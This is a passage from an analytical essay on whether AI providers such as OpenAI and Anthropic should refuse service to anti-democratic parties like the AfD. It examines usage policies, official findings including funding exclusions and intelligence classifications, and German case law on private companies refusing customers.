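The party first asks for a draft speech. If the speech is about rents, both companies allow it, and OpenAI lists help with speeches among its permitted uses. If the speech calls for taking the vote away from citizens born abroad, Anthropic has grounds to decline, because its users may not promote discriminatory practices based on national origin. Anthropic would have the same grounds if a mainstream party asked. A rule about uses can therefore conflict with the core of a party's programme, even though the provider never assessed the party. A historian who wants a summary of the same arguments for a lecture should still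 get one.

The second request is for **50,000 tailored messages**, each written for one voter on the basis of age, street and past donations. OpenAI refuses, even if party staff promise to read every message. Anthropic would have refused before 12 November, but its current rules allow the job if the messages are truthful, disclose that software wrote them and name the party as sender, and if the party holds the data lawfully. Neither company's answer depends on the party's aims.

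Next the party wants a membership database. This is ordinary administrative coding, and both companies allow it. A column that rates members' loyalty from their private messages is different, because Anthropic prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent, and OpenAI prohibits classifying people by behaviour or personal traits. Without such a feature, the party gets the same help as any other customer, unless Anthropic applies its clause on material support.

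After winning the state election, the party asks for a list of officials to dismiss. Every new government replaces some people, and German law lets ministers retire a small group of senior political officials at any time. A list of the posts in that group is public information. But the rules on profiling, surveillance and compiling dossiers to intimidate people all count against making a list of civil servants who have criticised the party online.

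A large grey area lies between these. Anthropic treats dismissing a worker as high-risk, but it asks only that a qualified person review the recommendation and that the worker be told AI was involved. It exempts internal research that is not itself the final recommendation. OpenAI likewise asks for human review of high-stakes employment decisions. These safeguards protect employees from software errors, but they would not stop a minister who wants to purge the administration and is willing to sign each dismissal. The party can also ask the model only to list department heads and their powers, then choose whom to dismiss itself. Claude's constitution could lead Claude to refuse if the party explained its purpose, but the party has no reason to explain it.

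Finally, the party loses the next election and asks for **a plan to stay in power**. OpenAI forbids election interference, and Anthropic forbids its users to help disrupt vote counting or certification, so a plan to block the count breaks both companies' rules. Claude's constitution also rules it out. These refusals would be the same for a liberal party. But some related requests are lawful. A party may want to know how to demand a recount, or ask about the Basic Law's provision allowing a defeated chancellor to stay on as caretaker until a successor takes office. The model has to answer such questions for any party, so a determined one could collect useful pieces of an unlawful plan from the answers.

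The fourth and fifth requests show what a provider loses when it ignores who is asking. Someone who knew the party's programme would read a question about judges' retirement dates differently. A provider can recover some of this context by reviewing all of an account's requests together, which means judging the customer's conduct and not its programme. But a party that fears such a review can spread its questions across several providers and private accounts.

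### What neutral rules let through

Critics who want providers to refuse service will point to the membership database. OpenAI's list of permitted uses covers much of the work that a party as weak as the NPD can't do for itself, including planning, research, data analysis and administration. OpenAI's rules would keep such a party from flooding voters with messages but let it use AI for nearly everything else.

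Defenders of use-based rules have to concede that no rule about uses can address the worry that a hostile party becomes strong by entirely permitted means, because that worry is about who benefits. They can still say that office work wrongs nobody, that the party's rivals get the same help, and that the provider will refuse when the party turns to intimidation or fraud. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, the provider also bears little blame for help this general and replaceable. These are good answers to the charge that the provider did something wrong, but they don't answer the worry about the party's growing strength.

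The second objection is that uniform limits have unequal effects. If a person needs three minutes to write one tailored message, 50,000 messages take 2,500 hours. A party with fifty paid staff working fifty hours each could finish in about a week, while a party with five volunteers working ten hours a week each would need almost a year. OpenAI's ban therefore delays the first party by about a week but makes the project impractical for the second. It favours parties that already have money, and a party's size is a poor guide to its loyalty to the constitution. The ban hurts the AfD much less than it hurts the NPD or a new party founded to oppose corruption.

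Governments may also get better terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants exceptions to selected partners case by case. Both companies attach conditions, and OpenAI gives national security work, not campaigning, as its example of an exception. Still, a party in office can negotiate through its ministries, which opposition parties can't do.

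Anthropic's lighter rules are fairer to small parties on this point, but they also let anti-democratic parties send tailored messages. A provider has to decide whether it minds that more than unfairness to small parties. If it thinks mass personal messaging threatens elections whoever does it, OpenAI's rule makes sense despite its side effects, but if its concern is fraud, Anthropic's rule is enough.

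Broad bans also stop people who threaten nobody. OpenAI's definition of campaigning covers ballot measures and implied advocacy, so a tenants' association can't use OpenAI's services to write to its 2,000 members about a rent referendum. OpenAI's ban on lobbying is just as wide. Anthropic dropped its own general ban after similar complaints, which is some evidence that the ban hindered harmless users. The tenants can still get help with one speech or slogan, and a volunteer can type the emails, but that extra work is a bigger burden for them than for a well-staffed lobby.

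Rules against falsehood cause less collateral harm but need more judgement. Anthropic forbids misleading information about parties and policies as well as "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at particular groups. Parties accuse each other of misleading the public every day, so a model that enforced these rules strictly would refuse to help with much of an ordinary election campaign. Loose enforcement would let most propaganda through. Someone has to decide what counts as false, and outsiders need enforcement data to check that the provider holds every party to the same standard.

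Limiting uses also reduces privacy, because to enforce the limits a provider has to monitor what its customers write. Those customers include parties drafting strategy for elections in which the provider may have an interest of its own. A provider that refused a party would never need to see the party's plans. Scanning automatically and letting staff read only flagged requests can reduce the problem, but a party that distrusts American technology companies still has a fair reason to keep its most sensitive work off their servers.

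## The case for following official findings that fall short of a ban

Some people want AI providers to consider a party's aims but don't trust company executives to judge them. They propose that providers rely on a court or public agency instead. A provider would serve every lawful party unless such a body made an adverse finding about it, and would restrict that party's access only while the finding stood. Providers could then take aims into account, which they can't do under rules that cover only how a party uses AI, and they wouldn't have to wait for a ban that may never come.

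Following an official finding has advantages over relying on a company's own opinion. Officials or judges have collected evidence under legal rules, and the party can usually challenge the result. Providers that follow the same finding will treat the party alike. A provider can also tell the party why it lost its account and how to get it back, without claiming expertise in constitutional law. But the rule is only as good as the finding behind it, and the available findings differ a great deal.

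### Exclusion from state funding

German parties that win enough votes receive public money, and their donors get tax relief. In July 2017, parliament responded to the NPD judgment by adding a paragraph to Article 21 of the Basic Law that excludes a party from state funding if its aims, or its adherents' behaviour, are "oriented" towards undermining or abolishing the free democratic basic order. Parliament chose that word because the paragraph on bans says "seeks", which the court had read as requiring that a party have some chance of success.

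The three bodies that can apply for a ban can also apply for an exclusion. Only the Constitutional Court can order an exclusion, by the same two-thirds majority as a ban. An exclusion lasts six years, and the applicants can ask the court to extend it.

All three bodies applied against the NPD in 2019. The party renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland") in 2023, and on 23 January 2024 the court excluded it from state funding for six years. The judges had to decide whether the amendment was itself constitutional, because no majority may abolish the principle of democracy, which includes equal opportunities for parties. They upheld it on the grounds that a democracy need not finance a party that is working to abolish it.

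The judges kept most of the test for a ban. The protected core is the same, and a party must work towards its aims systematically, so hostile opinions are not enough. They did not require potentiality, the possibility that the party could achieve its aims, because the new wording leaves it out and because parliament had written the amendment for parties like the NPD, whose aims were clear and whose prospects were poor. Exclusion from state funding is also milder than a ban, since the party can go on campaigning with its own money.

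The ruling changed little for Die Heimat. Its vote share had already fallen too low for direct subsidies, so it mainly lost tax advantages. The AfD would lose far more, since it gets nearly half its money from the state, according to Rundschau Online's *AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

Of all the findings short of a ban, this one gives a provider the strongest basis for refusing service. The court that decides on bans made it after a trial, published its reasons and set an end date. Unlike the 2017 judgment, it does not depend on the party's strength, so a provider does not have to justify refusing service despite a finding that the party is weak.

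However, the judges considered only whether the party should lose public money and tax relief. A provider that closes the party's software accounts adds a penalty that nobody argued about in court.

### Classification by domestic intelligence

The Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, monitors groups it thinks threaten the free democratic basic order. It may classify a party as a suspected case or, if the evidence becomes strong enough, as a confirmed extremist endeavour. Each of the sixteen states has its own office, with its own statute and sometimes its own labels.

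The Higher Administrative Court in Münster held, in a case that the AfD brought, that the agency must observe a party when there are factual indications of anti-constitutional efforts (OVG NRW 2024). The agency can choose only how intensively to observe and by what means. Humanistische Union's *Das Oberverwaltungsgericht für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen hat gegen die AfD entschieden* notes that the same judgment allows the agency to recruit informants in the party and to publish and explain the classification.

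Classification is much faster than a case before the Constitutional Court, and it can reach a large party that no one has applied to ban. But the agency decides in private and the party goes to court afterwards, whereas a ban requires the court to rule first. Classification was designed to help the agency decide how closely to watch a party and to warn the public about it, not to determine what the party may buy.

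### Criminal convictions

Criminal courts demand the strongest proof and judge conduct, but their verdicts often have little to do with democracy. In 2024 a court in Halle twice fined Björn Höcke, who leads the AfD in Thuringia, for using a slogan of the Nazi stormtroopers. The verdicts are evidence about Höcke's sympathies, but they don't establish what his party would do in government. In March 2025 a Paris court convicted Marine Le Pen and her party, the National Rally, of embezzling European Parliament money, an offence that a party of any persuasion could commit.

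The Greek case against Golden Dawn is much more useful. In October 2020, after a trial of more than five years, an Athens court found that the neo-Nazi party's leaders had run a criminal organisation, whose members had attacked migrants and killed the musician Pavlos Fyssas. Greece's constitution has no procedure for banning a party, so the verdict was as close to a ban as a Greek court could come. A provider could reasonably treat the verdict like the ruling on Die Heimat. A rule about convictions would have to name the offences that count, such as organised violence, intimidation of voters and election fraud, and require that the party's leaders were responsible for them.

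### The AfD's status since May 2025

The AfD shows how the rule would apply to a large party. The federal agency has treated it as a suspected case for years, and the courts upheld that status in 2022 and again in 2024. On 2 May 2025 the agency announced that it had reclassified the party as a confirmed right-wing extremist endeavour. It said an ethnic, descent-based idea of the German people prevailed in the party and was the basis of constant agitation that devalued whole groups. The AfD sued three days later and asked for an urgent order. On 8 May the agency promised to go back to treating the party as a suspected case until the court had ruled on that request.

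On 26 February 2026, the Cologne Administrative Court (VG Köln) barred Germany's domestic intelligence agency from classifying the AfD as confirmed extremist, treating it as such or publicly calling it that until the main case ends at first instance (*Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026).

Knauth's *Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März* (2026) reports that the Cologne judges were sufficiently certain that people within the AfD were working against the free democratic basic order. But the judges did not think this shaped the party enough to make its overall tendency hostile to the constitution. The court plans to hear the main case from 10 March 2027, and the losing side can appeal.

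In February 2026 the state office in Lower Saxony upgraded the AfD's branch there to its higher category, "object of observation of considerable importance". The administrative court in Hanover rejected the party's urgent application in June, and the Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg rejected its appeal on 29 October. That order cannot be appealed, but the main case is still pending in Hanover, according to Knauth's *Niedersachsen* (2026).

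The Lüneburg judges found that the branch distinguishes between German citizens and an ethnically defined German people, and that it disparages citizens from immigrant families because of their origins. They also cited its systematic contempt for Muslims and its attacks on democratic institutions and the courts. Much of the evidence was the branch's vocabulary, and MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) describes how the Hanover judges had collected terms such as "passport Germans", which implied a second class of citizen, and talk of a "population exchange".

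The Cologne and Lüneburg rulings are compatible because the Cologne court considered the whole national party, while the Lüneburg court considered one branch under a different statute. Both courts also ruled in urgent proceedings, where judges assess the evidence only provisionally.

On 6 September the AfD won the election in Saxony-Anhalt, where the state office has classified the party's branch as confirmed extremist since 2023. The AfD holds 39 of the 83 seats and needs 42 votes to elect Ulrich Siegmund premier in either of the first two rounds. The secret ballot is planned for 8 December. Knauth's *Keine Mehrheit für AfD-Mann Siegmund in Sicht* (2026) reported in November that the five deputies of the BSW, a left-populist party in talks with the AfD, wanted to abstain, and that 14 of the 15 Christian Democrats intended to leave the chamber.

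The result strengthened calls for a ban, though the AfD's opponents disagree about what to seek. In August, ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported that at least 1,051 lawyers had demanded an immediate application for a ban. According to Correctiv, Baden-Württemberg's premier, Cem Özdemir, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, wanted a case focused on four eastern branches. Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed that the federal and state governments examine every possible legal consequence, which would include exclusion from funding. In a May poll, 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

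None of this is an official finding. An open letter is an opinion, even if a thousand lawyers support it, and an application for a ban is an accusation by the party's competitors. A provider that acted on either would no longer be following the rule.

### What a provider would have had to do

One provider might restrict the AfD whenever the federal agency classifies it as confirmed extremist, while another might restrict each state branch based on the classification by its state's office.

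| Date | Event | Provider following the federal agency | Provider following the state offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Federal agency announces the upgrade | Restricts the whole party | Already restricts several branches, including Saxony-Anhalt |
| 8 May 2025 | Agency suspends the upgrade | Restores service | No change |
| February 2026 | Lower Saxony upgrades its branch | No change | Restricts that branch |
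| 26 February 2026 | Cologne court blocks the federal upgrade | Keeps serving the party | No change |
| 10 March 2026 | Lower Saxony keeps its label but softens the treatment | No change | Must decide which of the two counts |
| 6 September 2026 | AfD wins in Saxony-Anhalt | No change | Has restricted the winner throughout the campaign |
| 29 October 2026 | Lüneburg court lets the state upgrade stand | No change | Restricts the Lower Saxony branch, or continues to |
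| 8 December 2026 | Planned vote for premier | No change | No change yet, but an AfD government could soon control the office it follows |
| From 10 March 2027 | Main hearing in Cologne | May have to restrict the party again | No change |

A provider that followed the federal agency's finding would have cut the party off for six days. If it had given a month's notice, the finding would have lapsed before the restriction began. If the agency wins in Cologne in 2027, the provider would restrict the party again, and it would restore service a second time if an appeal court then suspended the classification. The party couldn't plan a campaign around these reversals, and the provider's sales staff couldn't plan around them either. Notice periods would prevent the short reversals, but only a rule that waits for final judgments would prevent the long ones.

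An official classification can leave unclear how a provider should treat a party, as the entry for 10 March 2026 shows. While the court in Hanover considered the case, the state interior ministry, Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Inneres, Sport und Digitalisierung (2026), kept the branch in the higher category but treated it in substance as a suspected case. Out of respect for the court, it largely gave up the most intrusive methods, such as the long-term use of informants. A provider could defend following either the formal category or the ministry's actual treatment, and its choice would decide whether the branch kept its account.

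The AfD's classification as a suspected case is the weakest official finding about the party but also the best tested, having survived a full appeal in Münster and become final in 2025. A provider that used this lower category would have had a stable rule for years. But suspicion is a poor reason to cut off a party that leads the national polls, since the domestic intelligence agency needs only factual indications of anti-constitutional efforts to classify a party this way.

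### Agencies that answer to ministers

An intelligence agency is part of the executive. The interior ministry oversees the federal office, which announced the upgrade four days before a new government took office. The AfD called the timing political. The Cologne ruling does not depend on whether it was, but a provider that acted on the announcement would have been relying on a body whose minister belonged to a rival party. In Lower Saxony, the office is a department of the interior ministry. When the Hanover court ruled in the office's favor, the minister, Daniela Behrens, called the decision an important interim victory in the ministry's press release, *Verwaltungsgericht Hannover lehnt Eilantrag der AfD Niedersachsen gegen Hochstufung durch Verfassungsschutz ab* (2026).

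Supporters of the rule can point out that the Münster court described a duty to observe, and that judges do sometimes stop the agency, as the Cologne court did. These are good answers for Germany once a court has ruled, but not in the months before. They help even less in countries where the executive can label its opponents without a legal procedure. In September 2025 President Trump declared antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organisation by executive order, although American law provides no process for designating domestic groups.

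Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties organisation, objects to the agency's existence. It regards a domestic intelligence service as incompatible with fundamental rights, and says political experts and civil rights groups could have established that the AfD is far-right without one. The Lower Saxony evidence supports the second claim to some extent, because speeches and posts are open to anyone. But if anyone can reach the finding, a provider might as well commission its own experts, and it would then be judging parties itself again.

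A more serious problem is that the rule would increase the agency's power. If the leading providers all followed the same classification, an interior minister's department could cut a party off from the best AI models with one announcement, despite the party privilege. This would happen without a parliamentary vote, and the officials may not have wanted it.

Public bodies already act on official classifications. In August 2026 Brandenburg banned AfD material from its schools because the state office had classified the party's branch there as extremist, according to Correctiv. In Lower Saxony, electoral committees barred several AfD politicians from standing in the local elections, including Stephan Bothe, a deputy leader of the state branch, as RTL's *AfD-Politiker in Niedersachsen von Kommunalwahl ausgeschlossen* (2026) reported. The committees doubted the candidates' loyalty to the constitution.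 The interior ministry admitted that this had not happened before, and the AfD called the exclusions arbitrary, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Zweifelhafte Verfassungstreue*. Three of them became final on 4 September, as ntv's *Drei AfD-Politiker endgültig nicht zur Wahl zugelassen* (2026) reported.

Those decisions applied to named people, who could challenge them in court. A provider that closed the whole branch's accounts on the same grounds would be much less precise than the committees.

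### Different states, different findings

The AfD is classified as confirmed extremist in Saxony-Anhalt but only as a suspected case at federal level. In Bavaria, the state's domestic intelligence office may observe the party, and in June 2026 the state's highest administrative court refused the party leave to appeal, according to BayVGH's *AfD darf vom bayerischen Verfassungsschutz beobachtet werden* (2026). Permission to observe a party is a much weaker finding than confirmed extremism, so a provider that followed the states' findings would treat the AfD differently in Bavaria and Saxony-Anhalt.

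The branches do differ, which is why Özdemir and Pistorius want to concentrate on the eastern ones. But some of the difference in findings comes from statutes, resources and each interior ministry's willingness to act, not from the party itself. Separate treatment would also be easy to evade. A restricted branch could use Alternita, the AfD's own AI tool, through the national party's contract. To stop this, the provider would have to restrict the national party, for which it has no finding, or ask the party to police its own branches.

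In Saxony-Anhalt, the state office is part of the interior ministry. If Siegmund becomes premier and his party takes that ministry, the AfD will oversee the officials who classified it. It could replace the head of the department, and the new head might withdraw the classification, claiming that the evidence was weak. A provider that followed the state office would then have to restore service to the AfD, and might later have to restrict one of its rivals. Reuters reported that other state governments were already considering how to deal with an AfD government on sensitive issues, and the provider would need to do so too.

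### Findings in captured states

In a captured state, the government controls the courts and agencies that are meant to check it. Their findings look like those of independent bodies, with case numbers and reasons, but they may target people who are defending democracy.

Turkey has also withheld state funding from a party, which is the mildest measure Germany has. In January 2023, four months before national elections, Turkey's constitutional court froze the state funding of the pro-Kurdish party HDP while it considered whether to ban the party. It lifted the freeze in March. A provider that treated every loss of state funding like a German exclusion from funding would have restricted a leading opposition party at the start of a campaign.

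Thailand is a harder case because the finding was final and reasoned. The Move Forward Party won the most seats in the 2023 election after promising to soften the law against insulting the monarchy. In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the system of government and ordered the party to stop. The party stayed lawful until the court dissolved it in August. The rule would have covered Move Forward for those six months, even though the party had proposed only that parliament amend a statute.

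Advocates of the rule could exempt captured states. A provider could use outside measures of judicial independence, such as those of the Varieties of Democracy project, instead of grading countries itself. It would still have to choose a threshold, which is difficult because courts usually lose their independence gradually, one appointment at a time. Annual scores are also published only after the changes they measure.

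### Which findings should count

A provider that wants to follow official findings without becoming an instrument of whoever makes them could act only when all of these conditions hold:

- an independent court made the finding, or upheld it after a full hearing in which the party could answer the evidence
- the published reasons show an attack on equal rights, free elections or the rule of law, or the use of violence or intimidation
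- the finding covers the part of the party that the provider would restrict
- the finding is in force, and the restriction ends when it does

The ruling on Die Heimat meets all four conditions until January 2030, and the Golden Dawn verdict met them too. The federal upgrade of the AfD has failed the first condition since the day it was announced, so the provider would not have closed the party's accounts in May 2025. The Turkish freeze does not qualify because it was provisional.

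Of the findings about the AfD, the one in Lower Saxony comes closest to meeting the conditions. Two courts have upheld it with detailed reasons, but only in urgent proceedings. If the provider insists on a full hearing, it will probably not restrict any part of the AfD before the next federal election, due in 2029, unless somebody applies for a funding exclusion soon and the court decides quickly. The funding case against the NPD took four and a half years. People who think the AfD is dangerous now will find this delay intolerable, and they have a point, because the conditions exclude the only findings that arrive in time.

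As a compromise, a provider could match its response to the finding. After a court upholds a classification in urgent proceedings, the provider could stop custom engineering for the branch concerned, a step that is easy to reverse. It would close accounts only after a final judgment, such as a funding exclusion. In Lower Saxony, this would have meant no custom work since June 2026 and otherwise normal service. The change would barely affect a party that had never asked for custom work, but the provider would no longer contribute its own labour to a branch that two courts believe is working against human dignity.

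The Thai ruling meets the third and fourth conditions and arguably the first, so the provider has to rely on the second to exclude it. That requires concluding that a country's highest court mistook an ordinary legislative proposal for an attack on democracy. The European Court of Human Rights offers a usable standard in *Yazar*, which protects parties that pursue a democratic change by legal means. But the provider would still be making a political judgement, which the rule was meant to avoid.

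That judgement is narrower than deciding what a party secretly wants, because the provider only has to assess one public document. But the provider would be under pressure from a government that can fine its local subsidiary or block its service, and would stand to lose far more by rejecting the court's finding than by accepting it.

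## Whether the law leaves providers free to refuse

A provider that turns a party away may have to defend the decision in court. The closest precedents are disputes over bank accounts, a hotel room, football tickets and Facebook pages. German courts, which have decided many of these cases, start from freedom of contract, so a private company may normally choose its customers. But they make exceptions when the state controls the company, when the company has already promised the service, or when the customer would lose a great deal without it.

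### Public banks and private banks

In March 2003 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a public savings bank could not use a political party's aims as grounds for cancelling its current account. Savings banks are public institutions, so constitutional rights bind them directly, even when they sign ordinary private contracts. They may cancel an account only for an objective reason, and because of the party privilege, hostility to the constitution was not one. Judges applied the same principle in 2018, when a Berlin branch of the NPD wanted to open an account.

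The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 22 February 2011* (2011), which concerned protests at Frankfurt airport, that fundamental rights directly bind even a company with private shareholders if the state has a controlling influence over it. The state has no such influence over OpenAI or Anthropic. But it probably does over a municipal IT firm that resells a frontier model to council groups, and it would over the publicly owned European AI service that some advocates of digital sovereignty want. Either would have to serve the AfD on the same terms as the Greens.

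Private banks have much more freedom. In 2009 one of them cancelled the account of a book and magazine publisher, citing only "fundamental considerations". The publisher suspected a political motive. The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht in Bremen (2011), the appeal court in the case, held that the bank did not have to explain itself. The court considered it legitimate for the bank to cancel because it disliked the publisher's politics and did not want to be associated with them, and held that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to discuss one's political reasons. In January 2013 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that a private bank may cancel without giving reasons, but it set the Bremen judgment aside and sent the case back because the lower courts had not established whether the people who signed the cancellation had the authority to do so.

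Two remarks by the Bremen judges would matter more to a party. They said the result might be different if no other bank would take the customer, which the publisher had not claimed. They also said the publisher could not benefit from the party privilege because it was not a party, so they did not have to decide whether a party could rely on the privilege against a private bank.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024) has since confirmed the rule for private banks. A cooperative bank had ended its business with a member it accused of making abusive remarks to staff. The judges held that the bank's standard terms could allow it to cancel without an objective reason, as long as it gave at least two months' notice and did not act in bad faith. They noted again that the customer had not claimed to be unable to find another bank. An AI provider could put a similar clause in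 its terms, and a German court would probably accept it if the customer could use another provider.

The case of Rote Hilfe, a left-wing association that pays for lawyers for people facing prosecution, shows how much a bank's freedom to refuse a customer depends on the kind of bank. Germany's domestic intelligence services have observed the association since at least 2012, but it is not banned. In November 2025 the US State Department listed a group called Antifa Ost as a terrorist organisation. A month later the savings bank in Göttingen cancelled Rote Hilfe's account, in a letter that mentioned only legal and contractual requirements. In court the bank pointed to the association's alleged links to Antifa Ost. It feared that the bank handling its international payments would cut it off, and it said that checking the account's transactions every day took 30% of a full-time post.

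The regional court, the Landgericht Göttingen (2026), ordered the savings bank to keep the account open until a final judgment. It held that a foreign state's sanctions against a group that neither Germany nor the EU had banned or sanctioned could not justify the cancellation. It also rejected the bank's fears for its reputation, because a reasonable observer who knew about savings banks' public duties would not conclude that the bank shared its customers' politics. The court found that the association faced an existential emergency, since without an account it could not pay staff or taxes or collect membership fees.

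Rote Hilfe's other bank, GLS, had also cancelled, and the association had failed to open an account elsewhere. The Bremen judges had this situation in mind when they made their reservation. But the Göttingen order relied on the savings bank's public status, so it does not show that a private bank would have had to keep the customer. It does show how pressure from Washington can affect a German organisation through a supplier that has no objection to it, and customers of American AI companies are even more exposed to that risk.

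### The NPD chairman's hotel booking

In 2009 the wife of Udo Voigt, then chairman of the NPD, booked four nights for the couple at a spa hotel. The tour operator confirmed the booking, then withdrew it and offered other hotels or a free cancellation. When Voigt asked why, the hotel banned him from the premises. It later explained that his political convictions did not fit its aim of giving every guest an excellent feel-good experience.

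In *Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzung* (2012), the Federal Court of Justice divided the case in two. The hotel had acted unlawfully in refusing Voigt the four nights it had already confirmed. A business needs particularly weighty reasons to back out of a contract, and the hotel had none. Voigt had stayed there several times without causing complaints. Other guests might dislike his presence, but the judges said that people in a multi-party democracy have to accept that they may meet a senior member of a lawful party, even at a spa.

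However, the hotel could ban him from future visits without an objective reason. A shop or airport terminal that admits everyone who behaves normally has to justify excluding an individual, because it has shown that it does not care who its visitors are. The judges thought a spa hotel was visibly different, since it appeals to a limited clientele and guests can expect it to reserve the right to choose them. They did not think the hotel lost this freedom by letting a tour operator sell some of its rooms.

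Voigt could not use Germany's General Equal Treatment Act either, because parliament had deliberately left political belief out of its rules on contracts. That left Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, which bars the state from disadvantaging anyone for their political opinions. Scholars disagree about how strongly it affects private disputes. The judges found that Voigt would lose in any case, because the ban affected only his leisure and the hotel had told him of it in writing, without embarrassing him in public.

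The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up Voigt's complaint in August 2019. *Judikaturauswertung 4 2019*, from the Austrian parliament's Rechts-, Legislativ- & Wissenschaftlicher Dienst, summarises the court's reasons. The hotel had no monopoly, and there were others nearby. Even if Article 3(3) had more effect between private parties than the general equality rule, judges would still have to balance it against the owner's freedom. Voigt might have had a better claim if people had been boycotting him everywhere or shutting him out of public life, but there was no sign of that.

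An AI provider that signs a one-year business contract with a party and cancels it after four months, only because of the party's aims, would need a much stronger justification than one that declined to sign or renew. Voigt's party had the same aims when the hotel confirmed his booking as when the hotel withdrew it. A provider that wants to refuse a party should therefore find out who its customers are before it commits to serving them.

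### The stadium ban

In 2006 a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich fan went to an away match in Duisburg. Fans fought after the game, and the police took about fifty people, including him, into custody to identify them. The Duisburg club then banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. It could do so because the football association, the league and the clubs had authorised one another to impose bans on their behalf. Prosecutors dropped the case because they considered any guilt minor, but the club kept the ban in place without hearing him. Bayern expelled him from the club and cancelled his season ticket.

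A football fan who challenged his stadium ban lost in every court, including the constitutional one, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) set limits on private exclusion that apply well beyond football. The court affirmed the usual rule that people may choose with whom they make contracts, and that the constitution's equality clause does not generally bind private parties. But it held that a ban needs an objective reason if the organiser has opened an event to a large public without distinguishing between individuals, and if exclusion considerably affects a person's ability to take part in social life. The court added that the same might apply to a company with a monopoly or a structural advantage.

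The objective reason can be fairly modest. The club needed specific and proven facts that supported a concern about future trouble, but it did not have to prove that the fan had committed a crime. His habit of going to matches with violent groups was enough. While the investigation was open, the club could rely on the authorities' suspicion, because organisers usually have no better evidence, but it had to check that the allegations were plausible. A club must also normally hear the person before banning them, and must give reasons on request so that the person can go to court.

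The judges decided the case under the general equality clause in Article 3(1). They did not say whether specific protections, such as the one for political opinions in Article 3(3), impose stricter limits on private companies. That question matters a great deal to political parties, and the 2019 decision in Voigt's case did not settle it either.

### Facebook and Der III. Weg

Der III. Weg ("The Third Path") is a tiny neo-Nazi party. In January 2019 it posted an article on Facebook that accused asylum seekers in Zwickau of repaying their hosts with violence and crime. Facebook classified the article as hate speech and blocked the party from posting for thirty days. After the party objected, Facebook disabled its profile. The ordinary courts refused to help, and the party went to the Federal Constitutional Court shortly before the European elections.

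On 22 May the Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore the party's access until the elections were over, according to the abstract of its order (2019). The judges did not decide whether Facebook had been right to remove the party. They said that no court had yet clarified how far the equality rules apply to social networks, which would take full proceedings. If they refused the order and the party later won its case, it would have missed the campaign. If they granted the order and the party later lost, Facebook would have hosted an unwelcome page for a few days. They considered the first mistake clearly worse, since Facebook advertised that more than 30 million people in Germany used it every month.

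A party that loses an AI account just before an election could make the same argument. A few weeks of service would be a small burden on a provider, and the judges in the Facebook case did not need to find that the party was likely to win its lawsuit. But harm would be harder to show in an AI case, because Facebook controlled access to an audience that the party could not reach in the same way elsewhere, whereas AI tools have substitutes. The party would need evidence that it couldn't switch in time, for instance because its canvassing software ran on one company's model.

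In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in two cases brought by users after Facebook deleted their posts about migrants. It held that Facebook may prohibit legal posts because it has its own rights as a business. But Facebook's terms had to commit it to telling users about a deletion at least afterwards, and about a planned account block in advance. They also had to commit it to giving the reason, letting the user respond and then deciding again. The terms at the time contained no such commitment, so the clauses on deletion and blocking were invalid and Facebook had to restore the posts.

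A provider could lose on procedure even if it had a good reason to act. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend an account on suspicion of a violation, but a German court that applied the 2021 reasoning to AI services would also expect notice and a right of reply. This is a small burden compared with the risk, since a provider can write both into its terms for every customer.

### Applying the stadium test to an AI subscription

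If the AfD, or an association of its members, sued a provider in Germany for closing its accounts, the stadium decision would be the party's best argument. The strength of that argument would depend on which product the party had lost.

**Is the service open to the public?** Consumer accounts are clearly open to the public, since the provider doesn't consider who opens one. Standard API access is nearly as open. A negotiated business contract is more like the spa hotel, and a custom deployment, where the provider's engineers choose which projects to take on, is hardly public.

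The provider could try to avoid the test by announcing its conditions in advance. The Federal Court of Justice lets a business open to the public attach lawful conditions to entry if outsiders can recognise them. Anthropic's ownership rule is a condition of this kind. A published rule excluding every political party would also be fairly safe, because it would not single anyone out. A rule naming one party would be more vulnerable, because the rule itself would make the distinction that the party was complaining about.

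**Does exclusion have a considerable impact on taking part in social life?** A party challenging a single provider would most likely fail on this question. The young fan was shut out of every major football ground in the country, while Voigt was barred from only one of several hotels in a town. A party that loses Claude can still buy ChatGPT or Gemini, or run an open-weight model, so its position is closer to Voigt's. The judges in the stadium case also listed factors that decide how strongly constitutional rights affect private disputes, including the inequality between the two sides and the importance of the service to society. Both factors favour the party more every year as AI becomes part of ordinary office work.

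The answer might change if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refused, because the AfD's Alternita relies on all three. In the stadium case the clubs had authorised each other to impose bans, and providers that shared a list of excluded parties would be doing something similar. If they refused separately, each could point to the others as alternatives until all had refused. Remarks by the Bremen judges and by the constitutional court in Voigt's case suggest that a general boycott would count in the customer's favour. Neither court said which company would then have to take the customer back.

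Misuse of the service is the objective reason for refusal that a provider could most easily defend. If a party's staff had used a model to run fake accounts, the provider could cite specific facts about conduct it has a legitimate interest in preventing, without having to wait for a conviction.

A party's aims are a much less certain reason for refusal. In the stadium case, the reason related directly to the service, since a violent fan endangers the match. A party that wants to disenfranchise naturalised citizens doesn't make an API less safe for other customers. The provider would have to rely on its freedom not to contribute, its reputation or its staff's objections. The Bremen judges thought such a motive legitimate, but the bank in that case needed no reason at all. A court applying the stadium test might also find that the exclusion was based on political opinion and that Article 3(3)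 therefore required a stronger reason.

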